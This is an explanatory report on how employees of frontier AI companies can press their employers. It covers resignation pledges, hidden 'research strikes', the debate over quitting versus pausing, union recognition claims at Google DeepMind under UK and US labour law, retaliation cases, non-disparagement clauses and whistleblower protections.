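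Frontier AI staff do not appear to have made a pledge of this kind in public. The OpenAI letter of 2023 resembled one, because each signature made it safer for the next person to sign. But the letter had no threshold, and its signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign". Microsoft's job offer gave the threat much of the credibility that a binding promise would otherwise have had to provide.

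Halberstadt advises people who join a frontier company to set explicit, public red lines before they start. Setting them early is worthwhile even without a formal pledge, because new employees have less stock to lose and fewer friends at the company. Halberstadt also thinks resigning, especially alongside colleagues, would probably influence the employer and the public far more than never taking the job.

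### "Research strikes"

Staff can also stay and refuse only the work that matters most to the company. Lovely, quoting The Guardian, writes that in May 2026 the organisers at Google DeepMind were considering "research strikes". Participants would stop work likely to significantly improve core products such as Google's Gemini model, but continue with smaller updates so that managers would not notice the strike.

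This would cost participants much less than resigning, because they would keep their salaries and stock. It would also keep their knowledge from rivals. Refusal is also easy to hide in research, because good ideas arrive irregularly and a manager cannot easily tell a strike from a run of bad luck.

A hidden strike is a poor bargaining tool, however, because an employer that has not noticed it has no reason to make concessions to end it. If the organisers announce a strike without saying who is taking part, managers may blame any disappointing result on disloyalty and watch everyone more closely. Participants would also take a legal risk. American law generally does not protect people who do only part of their job while drawing full pay, and in Britain a union would normally have to hold a ballot first.

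The threat of research strikes did not persuade Google to recognise the DeepMind unions, which later took their claim to the Central Arbitration Committee. A secret strike may have slowed some work at DeepMind, but outsiders could not tell.

Open refusal has a better record. In 2018, nine Google engineers told their managers they would not build a security feature for military contracts, and the company postponed it. They won the delay without resigning because Google knew exactly what they were refusing to do and needed them to do it. Google might have disciplined a team with fewer senior allies.

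### Whether to leave at all

Some critics of AI companies think that concerned employees should simply leave. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) calls this position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, employees who take the danger seriously should quit, whatever their role, even if they think their company is morally better than its rivals, and careful companies and countries should stop whether or not anyone else does.

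Alexander would prefer a global pause on AI development, which he calls Plan A, but wants a fallback if governments fail to agree on one. Under his Plan C, the most careful companies would agree among themselves to pause for as long as their lead over everyone else lasted. They would spend this time on alignment research with very advanced models. Just before their rivals caught up, they would release a system they hoped was safe. Plan C requires careful companies to be ahead and to have good alignment teams. Alexander argues that it is less likely to work if their most worried employees leave.

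In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks moderate forms of stopping and warning would probably help even Plan C, though he is unsure. He also writes that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's case supports this claim if the aim is to inform the public and encourage colleagues to speak, but not if the aim is to slow a company down.

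In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because each group can decide that it is the responsible one and speed up to stay ahead of the others. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff already reason like this. If every company's employees did, nobody would leave and the race would continue, with everyone believing they were acting responsibly.

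Alexander has replied that asking one side to give up is different from asking both sides to stop. He thinks war is evil but would not want good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he thinks nobody should have nuclear weapons but would not want one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

Pace answers with a story in which Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a second group arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that had defeated the cartels would still have to decide whether to arrest the second group. The Ukrainian soldiers in Alexander's comparison are defending their country from an attack, whereas Pace's second group is itself a danger to the people it promises to protect. Much of the dispute is about which of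 the two a careful AI company resembles. Someone who thinks Anthropic could lose control of its own models will find Pace's comparison closer, while someone who mainly fears its rivals will prefer Alexander's.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers an option between leaving and carrying on. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander has attacked a weak version of a pause. In Irving's stronger version, one company would halt its work on more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products without dismissing them. It would resume training if other companies did not follow. The company could define the pause for its own teams, which would be simpler than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

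Irving's proposal gives staff something to ask for before they resign. A researcher who does not want to make models more capable could request a transfer to alignment, and a team could make the same request together. The company would keep its people and could restart the work later, so it would lose less than if they left. But it would still lose a great deal from a pause of several months, and rivals would have a strong incentive to use the time to get ahead.

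Irving also points out that a promise to pause only if others do, which may sound easier than pausing alone, requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Companies rarely do this. Employees who sign a conditional pledge face the same problem when they must judge whether their employer has crossed a red line.

Alexander's two essays are more consistent than they may seem. He opposes a walkout that would weaken only the most careful company, but favours joint action by staff across companies, which could also restrain its rivals. Employees who share his view that their company is the most careful have reason to stay and organise. Those who think the company's own work is the main danger have reason to leave even if nobody joins them, and waiting for a pledge to reach its threshold could keep them there for years. Alignment researchers have a harder choice than people who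 train models, because leaving may make the next system less safe without delaying it.

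## Seeking union recognition at an AI company

An employer has to keep meeting a recognised union for years, whereas a threat to resign works only while the employer believes it. By early December 2026, no frontier AI company was known to have recognised a union for its researchers. Staff at Google DeepMind in London had come closest, with a claim before the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) under rules that Parliament had recently made easier for unions.

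### Getting into the building

A union needs members before it can ask for recognition. Since 30 October 2026, British unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces to recruit members. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) describes model terms that include weekly visits and meetings with employees, since circulating an email does not count as direct access. An employer that keeps refusing access can be fined up to £500,000 (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

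On 2 November Prospect, a union for professional and technical staff, announced an access agreement with Google. Prospect can now speak to more than 7,000 UK employees in person and online, and hold sessions at Google's offices. It had made a similar agreement with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 people. Google said it had acted "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and wanted to preserve the "respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Employers often use "direct dialogue" to mean dealing with staff without a union, so the agreement is not a sign that Google would welcome recognition.

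Prospect still has to recruit enough members to seek recognition, which it hopes will give staff a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Two other unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, are behind the DeepMind claim, and the three unions' efforts could conflict. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC's guide to applications made since 30 October, the CAC cannot accept a claim if another union already has a bargaining agreement covering even one worker in the proposed unit. If Google had voluntarily recognised Prospect for all its UK staff before the CAC accepted the DeepMind claim, the claim would probably have failed. There is no sign that Google planned this, but unions recruiting at the same company would be wise to agree early which workers each will represent.

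### The request and the refusal

The legal procedure starts when the union sends the employer a letter that names the union and describes the bargaining unit it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to reply. If it agrees, the union is recognised and the procedure ends.

CWU members at DeepMind voted in spring 2026 to ask for recognition, with 98% in favour. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that staff in general had not voted. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage without the number of members, so the result doesn't show how many staff supported the request. Google DeepMind's spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was true because the members had voted only on whether to ask for recognition.

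The unions sent their letter in early May. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that in it John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, hoped that "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary". The company refused on 19 May, at about the end of the ten working days. It offered to meet the unions through Acas, a publicly funded service that helps employers and workers settle disputes. Alliance News quotes the company as calling this "a standard next step".

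An employer that refuses but offers to negotiate gets another 20 working days, which the two sides can agree to extend. Reuters noted at the time that the offer delayed any move to force recognition. A union can hardly turn such an offer down, because it loses its right to apply to the CAC if the employer proposes Acas's help in time and the union rejects the proposal or fails to answer within ten working days. An employer can therefore delay the process by about a month without conceding anything.

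The DeepMind talks lasted much longer than the 20 days, which would have ended in mid-June. The unions did not apply until 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny, Chadfield said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise" and left them to human resources and labour relations staff. The company replied that it had "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed" and had acted in good faith throughout. The talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is fairer. Both could be true, because the law allows an employer to attend every meeting and still refuse recognition.

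### Before the committee

A panel of three decides each application. One member has experience representing employers, another has experience representing workers, and the committee's chair or a deputy presides. The employer must have at least 21 workers, the union must be independent of the employer, and unions applying jointly must show that they will cooperate.

The main test is whether at least 10% of the workers in the proposed unit belong to the union. If the employer disputes the figure, a CAC official compares the union's list of members with the employer's list of staff and reports the totals to both sides without names. This protects members who are afraid of being identified. But the employer receives a copy of the application, so organisers should keep names out of it.

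Until April 2026, a union also had to show that most workers in the unit would probably support recognition, usually with a petition. This requirement ended on 6 April, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Ministers can also reduce the 10% test to as little as 2%. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they have to consult first, and 10% applies until they make new regulations. Even under the old rules, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) accepted most applications in the year to March 2026, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2025/26* (2026).

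Acceptance also carries a risk for the union, because afterwards it cannot make another claim for substantially the same group for three years, even if it withdraws. Before acceptance, it can withdraw and reapply at any time. The CWU and Unite had already brought a claim against Google UK Limited, listed in the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), so the panel has to check that the new one is not barred by this rule. A defeat in early 2027 would stop these unions from applying again until about 2030, by which time AI may be doing much of the researchers' work. Another union, such as Prospect, could still apply.

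**By early December there was no public sign that the CAC had accepted the DeepMind claim or ordered a ballot.** The panel normally has ten working days to decide whether to accept a claim, which in this case ended on 26 November, but it can give itself longer. In November the organisers told colleagues to expect a ballot in the coming months, and on 1 December Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote "soon". If the panel accepted the claim on 26 November and every later stage took its full time without extensions, voting would finish in late February 2027. Voting could take place in January if the two sides quickly agreed on who was in the bargaining unit. The CAC publishes its decisions online.

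### A thousand people or twelve hundred

Some reports say the DeepMind unions would represent 1,000 people and others say 1,200, but none explains the difference. Most likely, 1,200 is the headcount of the whole London office, and 1,000 is either a rounded figure or the size of a narrower group within the office, such as staff in product-focused roles. The CWU's own figure, "over 1,000 workers", fits both numbers.

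The CAC will have a more exact count, because an employer must send it the name, date of birth and job category of everyone in the proposed unit within five working days of learning of an application. The union learns the total and the job categories. This table shows what the difference would mean under the current rules.

| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed for the CAC to accept the claim | 100 | 120 |
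| Members needed if ministers cut the test to 2% | 20 | 24 |
| Members needed to win without a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| Yes votes needed if half the unit votes | 251 | 301 |
| Minimum yes votes under the rules before April 2026 | 400 | 480 |

If the lower figure describes a narrower bargaining unit, about 200 people in the same office would have no union negotiating for them, and Google could ask some of them to do work that union members refused. A narrow unit is easier to win where support is concentrated in a few teams, but a broad one gives the union more control over the work.

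If the employer and the union cannot agree on the bargaining unit, the CAC allows 20 working days for talks and then has ten more to decide. It considers both sides' views, the workers' jobs and locations, existing bargaining arrangements and the drawbacks of splitting a workforce into small groups. It gives the most weight to whether the unit is compatible with effective management, so employers can argue on that ground that certain staff do not belong in it.

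UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, are in a similar dispute and belong to the same CWU branch as the DeepMind staff. Their union, Wiki Workers United, gives its account in *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). On 24 June, the union asked for recognition for everyone in the UK whom a company called Safeguard employs on the foundation's behalf. Safeguard wanted to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff because of possible conflicts of interest. The union replied that managers work under the same terms as everyone else and should help negotiate them.

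The union applied to the CAC on 6 August and passed the membership check two weeks later. The committee did not schedule a hearing on the unit until 29 October and planned to decide by 20 November, nearly five months after the first letter and before anyone had voted. A similar argument at DeepMind might concern senior researchers who lead teams. Removing them from the unit could deprive the union of some of the people Google would find hardest to replace.

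If the CAC changes the bargaining unit, it checks again that at least 10% of the workers in the new unit are union members. A union with most of its support in one department could fail this second check after passing the first.

### Winning the vote

The CAC can order recognition without a ballot if more than half the unit belongs to the union. It must still hold a ballot if it thinks a vote would improve relations at work or has good evidence that many members do not want the union to bargain for them. The DeepMind unions asked the CAC to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which suggests they had not yet recruited a majority.

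Until April, a union could win a majority of the votes cast and still lose because of low turnout. Yes votes had to come from at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* describes turnout rules as a common obstacle even for unions with plenty of support. A union now needs only a majority of the votes cast.

The change could decide the result at DeepMind. The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the 1,200 staff would vote and most voters would vote yes. If 600 people voted, 301 yes votes would now be enough. Under the old rule the union would have needed 480, or 80% of those voting.

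But a union that wins with the support of a quarter of the office may struggle afterwards. Managers could fairly doubt that the other three-quarters would back it in a dispute, so it would have less leverage. Organisers therefore still have good reason to seek a high turnout. People will have to vote at work or by post, because the government does not plan to allow electronic voting in recognition ballots until 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK Advances Trade Union Balloting Reforms* (2026).

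Only people who were in the unit when the CAC received the application, and who still work there, can vote. Osborne Clarke explains that fixing the unit's size on that date stops an employer from diluting support by hiring more people. But at a fast-growing AI company, this means many new employees will have no vote on a union that will bargain for them.

Union supporters who resign lose their vote on recognition. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher involved in the union effort, left over the company's military contracts and then publicly criticised its lifelong non-disparagement clause. Staff told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made managers more hesitant to oppose the union. Liguori may therefore have helped the campaign more by leaving than by staying to vote, but few departures attract so much attention.

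Once the CAC accepts a claim, the union has five working days to request meetings with staff under the recognition procedure, and the committee cannot extend that deadline. Both sides must avoid unfair practices such as threatening workers or paying them to vote a certain way. A union that complains no longer has to show that the conduct could have changed anyone's vote. The CAC can order the offender to put things right, and if an employer disobeys, it can declare the union recognised without a ballot. Both sides may still argue their case. The employees Steinhorn interviewed said that DeepMind's managers at first claimed unions were undemocratic, but they thought the argument had failed to persuade staff.

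### What recognition would deliver

Even if the unions won recognition, the law would only require Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The organisers' email to UK staff asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might win a place in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on Alphabet's board, but the CAC cannot order Google to grant any of these.

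Even on pay, the law guarantees only a procedure for negotiating. The two sides have 30 working days to agree on how they will negotiate, then 20 more with the CAC's help. After that, the CAC can impose a method, and a court can order the company to follow it. If the ballot ended in February 2027, a reluctant employer could delay an imposed method until May, a year after the unions' first letter. The employer would then have to attend the meetings and consider the unions' proposals, but it could reject them all.

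The unions would probably have a better chance of widening the agenda before the ballot than after it. Google can settle voluntarily until shortly before the CAC has to arrange the vote, and a voluntary agreement can cover any subject both sides accept. A company worried about losing might offer a joint committee on military work to avoid a public campaign. The unions would then have to decide whether to accept a weak committee or insist on a ballot that could bring them only talks about pay.

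Recognition would still be useful to staff who care mainly about weapons. Google could not apply to end recognition for three years, and the union would meet managers regularly and be organised enough to ballot for a strike. The organisers also hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will do the same. But someone who joined only to stop a military contract might be disappointed by a first year spent on salaries and holidays. If such members left, the union would lose some of its most committed people just as it began to negotiate.

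If the unions lost a ballot, Google could still recognise them voluntarily, according to the government's guide *Ballot on union recognition*. But it would have little reason to do so.

### American routes

American staff can petition the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) for an election, ask their employer to recognise a union voluntarily, or form a union that has no right to bargain. The table compares these routes with the British procedure.

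| Route | Support needed | What staff could gain |
|---|---|---|
| British recognition through the CAC | 10% membership to apply, then a majority of members or of votes | Talks on pay, hours and holidays; other subjects only by agreement |
| NLRB election | Signatures from 30% of the unit, then a majority of votes | Bargaining over pay, hours and other working conditions, perhaps including a right to refuse projects |
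| Voluntary recognition in the US | A majority of the unit and the employer's consent | The same bargaining rights, often sooner |
| Union without bargaining rights | None | Petitions, publicity, advice and mutual support |

**An NLRB election** requires more support at the start than the British procedure, but gives the winning union more to bargain about. A defeated union can usually try again after one year, compared with three in Britain. Supervisors cannot be in the bargaining unit, so a researcher who manages a team in California would be unable to vote, while a counterpart in London might be able to.

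American employers can also delay. The New York Times refused to recognise a union of its software staff in 2021 and disputed who belonged in the unit. The staff won their election in March 2022 by 404 votes to 88, but did not reach a contract until December 2024, after a strike during the week of the presidential election. A frontier AI company could release several generations of models in that time. But American campaigns can also move quickly. American employees of the Wikimedia Foundation began their campaign after their British colleagues and had voted overwhelmingly for a union by early September 2026, when the British staff were still waiting to learn who could vote.

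**Voluntary recognition** avoids much of this if the employer is willing. In January 2023 Microsoft recognised a union of about 300 testers at its video-game subsidiary ZeniMax, after agreeing to stay neutral while they organised. By the end of the year ZeniMax had promised to tell the union about any use of AI that might affect its members' work and to bargain over the effects if asked. When it recognised the union, Microsoft needed regulators' approval to buy another games company, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with labour. An AI company about to seek approval for a merger might be similarly receptive. But the testers won a say only in how AI affected their own jobs, not in the AI that Microsoft sells.

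Staff can organise without bargaining rights, as the Alphabet Workers Union has done. About 230 Google workers announced the union in January 2021 with support from the Communications Workers of America, a US union separate from Britain's CWU. It accepts contractors as well as employees, and it can speak about any subject because its demands don't have to fit a legal list of bargaining topics. In July 2026 its members rallied for protection against layoffs.

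Only a small fraction of Alphabet's staff belong to the union, so a company-wide election would be very hard to win. The union could instead build a majority in one research group and petition for an election there, although Google might argue that the proper bargaining unit is much larger. DeepMind's American employees can already join the union, whatever happens in London.

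## Retaliation and the legal protection against it

Members of the Alphabet Workers Union can speak about any subject, but Google can lawfully dismiss them for some of what they say and do. Most American employment is "at will", so an employer may dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. The constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government, so staff who protest against a private company need a specific statute to protect them. British law gives more general protection against unfair dismissal, but most employees need two years' service to claim it, a requirement that falls to six months in January 2027.

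### Dismissals since 2019

In November 2019 Google dismissed four engineers who had helped to organise colleagues, partly against work for US Customs and Border Protection. The company told The Verge (2019) that they had committed "intentional and often repeated violations of our longstanding data security policies". Soon afterwards it dismissed a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up that told colleagues about their labour rights when they visited the website of an anti-union firm Google had hired. Google said it dismissed her because she had not obtained proper approval for the code.

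The NLRB, which rules on retaliation and runs union elections, brought a complaint against Google in 2020. Fortune (2021) reports that one of the engineers, Laurence Berland, settled privately in July 2021 and that Google still denied wrongdoing. The others settled in 2022, so no judge decided whether data security was the real reason for the dismissals.

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers whom Amazon fired in April 2020, fared better. They had led the company's staff climate group and publicly supported warehouse workers during the pandemic. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. After NLRB officials found merit in their case, the company agreed in September 2021 to pay their lost wages. Their case was easier than one about a customer's conduct because warehouse safety is plainly a working condition.

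The largest group of dismissals followed sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, on 16 April 2024. The protesters opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. In a judge's account of the Sunnyvale protest, reported by Legal Newsline, more than a dozen employees went to the floor where the head of Google Cloud had his office, which was open and empty, and some taped up a banner inside. About ten left when security asked them to move. Five stayed and read out their demands on a livestream, and police arrested them that evening. Police also arrested four people in New York.

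Google dismissed more than 50 people, according to Courthouse News, more than five times the number arrested. It cited its code of conduct and other policies, HR Dive reports. The workers allege in their lawsuit that Google's dismissal notices accused them of making colleagues feel unsafe, and that Google disciplined none of the counter-protesters, according to Bloomberg Law.

The workers complained to the NLRB that Google had punished "participation (or perceived participation)" in a protest about their working conditions, as Claims Journal reports. That case was still open in September 2025. The same month, a federal judge let nine of them continue a separate lawsuit under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids retaliation against people who oppose discrimination at work. Law360's *Anderson et al v. Google LLC* (2025) lists this as the latest ruling. The judge found only that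 the court needed more facts, and did not rule that the sit-ins were lawful. The workers could use Title VII only because they had protested against alleged discrimination towards Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues as well as against Nimbus.

Microsoft dismissed at least seven people in 2025 after protests over its work for the Israeli military, including one who had already given notice. Two had interrupted its 50th anniversary event in April, and another had interrupted a speech by the chief executive in May. Microsoft dismissed four more in August after a sit-in at its president's office and protests on its campus. It called the first interruption misconduct designed to cause maximum disruption, and cited serious breaches of its policies for the August dismissals. No labour board appears to have ruled on these dismissals.

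In May 2026, an AI engineer in Britain brought a legal claim alleging that Google had dismissed them over similar protests (Booth, 2026, *UK: AI engineer files legal claim against Google*). No result had become public by early December. The year's clearest result was a defeat for workers at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The company had dismissed eight employees in 2022 after they circulated a letter calling Elon Musk "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" (*The NLRB just gave up on SpaceX workers*). SpaceX's president said at the time that the letter had made colleagues feel pressured to sign. The NLRB brought a complaint in 2024 but dropped it in 2026, saying that SpaceX fell under the National Mediation Board instead.

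That agency administers the labour law for railways and airlines. Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* notes that this law lacks equivalent protection for collective protest. SpaceX might argue that the law now covers xAI's researchers too, although their work has little to do with transport.

In nearly all these cases the employer cited the workers' conduct rather than their beliefs. Both sides can be partly right, because a worker may have broken a rule that the company would have ignored if the worker had not been organising. The public record leaves out quieter retaliation, such as a poor review or a lost promotion.

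### Whom American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity for "mutual aid or protection". To be protected, a worker must show that they count as an employee, that they acted with or on behalf of others, and that their purpose related to their interests as workers.

Supervisors do not count as employees. The Act defines a supervisor, whatever their job title, as someone with authority to use independent judgement in at least one of several tasks, such as hiring, disciplining, promoting or assigning other workers. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the NLRB held that nurses who regularly assigned colleagues to patients were supervisors, and that such work can make someone a supervisor even if it takes up as little as 10–15% of their hours. A senior researcher who decides who works on which experiment could therefore lose protection without having the power to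 dismiss anyone.

Congress excluded supervisors from the Act's protection in 1947 because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who ran their workforce. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to managers in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), excluding people who make and carry out company policy even if they supervise nobody. An AI company might argue that a researcher who writes its rules on when a model is safe to release is a manager in this sense. The researcher could reply that giving expert advice is different from deciding policy, and the Act expressly covers professional employees.

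The Act also excludes independent contractors. It usually doesn't protect employees who complain alone, unless they are trying to start group action or raising a complaint that colleagues share. One engineer who emails the chief executive about a dangerous model may have no protection, while two engineers who email about their workload would.

### Concern for colleagues and concern for the public

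"Mutual aid or protection" covers much more than a worker's own pay. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed an anti-union measure in the state constitution. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees, holding that workers may try to improve their position through politics, courts and other channels outside their company. But it added that some causes are too weakly connected to workers' interests as employees to be protected.

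That qualification is a serious problem for AI staff. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The NLRB held that the Act did not protect the call, because the employees were worried about the residents, not their own working conditions. By the same reasoning, a company could argue that researchers who warn that a model might help someone make a weapon are acting for the public and so are not protected.

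The outcome can depend on how closely the two concerns overlap. A federal appeals court took a more generous view in *Misericordia Hospital v. NLRB* (1980), protecting a nurse who helped write a critical report for a hospital inspection body. The report dealt partly with short staffing, which affected nurses as well as patients. AI testers who object to a release because they had only a week to test the model can make the same connection. Staff who object only to a military customer have a harder case to make, though asking for a personal right to refuse the work would help here too.

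The Alphabet Workers Union used this connection when Google restricted what staff could say about the government's antitrust case against the company. The union argued that the outcome could affect workers' jobs, and CWA reports that Google then reached an agreement protecting their right to speak about the case.

### How a protest loses protection

Workers with a protected aim can lose their protection by how they pursue it. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court allowed a company to dismiss workers who had seized two of its buildings, even though the company had broken labour law. Workers who hold a shorter stoppage on an employer's premises may stay protected. The NLRB considers how long they stayed, whether they stopped others from working and whether the employer told them to leave. At Sunnyvale, the ten or so who left on request would have a stronger claim than the five who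 stayed for hours, and someone Google only suspected of taking part would have an even stronger one. All of them would first have to connect the protest to their working conditions.

Workers can lose legal protection when they criticise their employer in public. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), known as *Jefferson Standard*, television technicians in a contract dispute with their station had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court ruled that the station could dismiss them for disloyalty. An AI employee who posts that the company's model is dangerous is in a similar position unless the post also explains the dispute with the employer. Workers also risk losing protection if they make claims they know to be false or leak confidential data.

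### Waiting for the labour board

A dismissed worker has six months to file a charge. An NLRB regional office investigates it, and a judge hears the case only if the agency's general counsel, or an official acting for the counsel, issues a complaint. The Board's members then review the judge's decision, and the losing side can go to a federal appeals court. Workers cannot bring the case themselves if the general counsel declines, which is why the SpaceX engineers lost this route when the agency withdrew.

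The main question is often why the employer acted. Under the test the NLRB set in *Wright Line* (1980), the board's lawyers must show that protected activity was a motive for the dismissal. The employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This test would have applied to Google's data security argument in 2019 if the case had reached a decision.

Even when a worker wins completely, the case may cost a large company little. Fortune notes that the NLRB can order an employer to reinstate workers with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, and that appeals can take years. The NLRB also deducts from back pay what the worker has earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher who joins a rival on the same salary a month after being dismissed might therefore receive about one month's pay. Someone who cannot find another job would receive much more, but has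 to live without a salary while the case continues.

After President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the NLRB, the board went 345 days without the three members it needs to decide cases, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy, who had represented employers for four decades, and gave the Democrat David Prouty a second term. Republicans now hold three seats to the Democrats' one. By custom the NLRB needs three votes to overturn a precedent, so Republicans have enough votes to undo decisions that had helped unions, as Wiessner (2026) reports in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*.

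In December 2026 the NLRB was working again, but workers had reason to be wary of it. In August its general counsel, Crystal Carey, had issued a memorandum listing Biden-era precedents to reconsider. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* describes how student residential assistants at Stanford cancelled their union election in October, the day before it was due. They feared that the university's appeal would let the NLRB take bargaining rights away from student workers across the country. AI staff who argued something new in a case, such as that a warning about public safety counts as mutual aid, would run a similar risk of creating a bad precedent for other workers.

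The agency has also closed its Memphis office to save money, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*. But it still rules against large companies. In April 2026 a three-member panel found that Google had illegally refused to bargain with a union representing some contract staff, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports. An official had certified the union's election in 2023, and Google can now contest the result in court.

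### Contracts that silence staff

A company can also discourage criticism without dismissing anyone. OpenAI used to pay many employees largely in units that gave them a share of its profits. They could sell these units only when the company arranged a sale. The documents they signed on joining said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, even vested ones. A general release normally means giving up legal claims, but the one leavers received also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI and a ban on revealing that the promise existed.

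Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and said the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public that May, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the threat and released most former staff from their promises. But the clause could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced it, since few would risk most of their savings on the assumption that it wouldn't.

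The "right to warn" letter appeared the next month with thirteen signers, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many dangers from AI came from conduct that was still legal. They asked for an end to bans on criticism and for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and independent experts. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably worry about who would decide that the channels had failed.

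Google DeepMind kept its lifelong clause for much longer. Sofia Liguori worked there on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. Liguori says the company also deleted her internal posts sharing articles that contained the word "genocide", under a policy against aggressive language. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026. She formally resigned on 20 October.

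Liguori then published her employment contract, including the clause. Steinhorn reports that she found no other frontier company with such a restrictive clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of Liguori's former colleagues joined a discussion about it. One thought that if the company could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people."

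In response, Google began leaving the clause out of new contracts and said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. In early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticised the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) noted at the time that existing contracts had not changed, but by December Google was considering changing those too.

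This was a real concession, made within about two weeks of Liguori's resignation, but it was incomplete. The executive's assurance covered only people who had left, so current staff could still face discipline for public criticism. It was also only a statement to staff, and an amended contract would be safer to rely on.

British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing report. But much of what Liguori wanted to say was a moral judgement about military work, which may not qualify for this protection. In the United States, the NLRB ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that employers may not offer employees severance agreements with broad bans on criticism. The ruling doesn't cover supervisors. A Biden-era Board made the decision, so the present Board may reconsider it.

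### What whistleblower laws add

Whistleblower laws can protect a person who acts alone, and many protect managers. However, they cover only certain kinds of information, reported to certain recipients. The table gives the main rules for AI staff in simplified form.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate |
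| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal AI law, a security weakness, or a serious danger to the public | Managers, regulators or Congress |
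| EU whistleblower directive, for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in some cases |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | A crime, a breach of legal duty, or a danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer or a regulator; the press under strict conditions |

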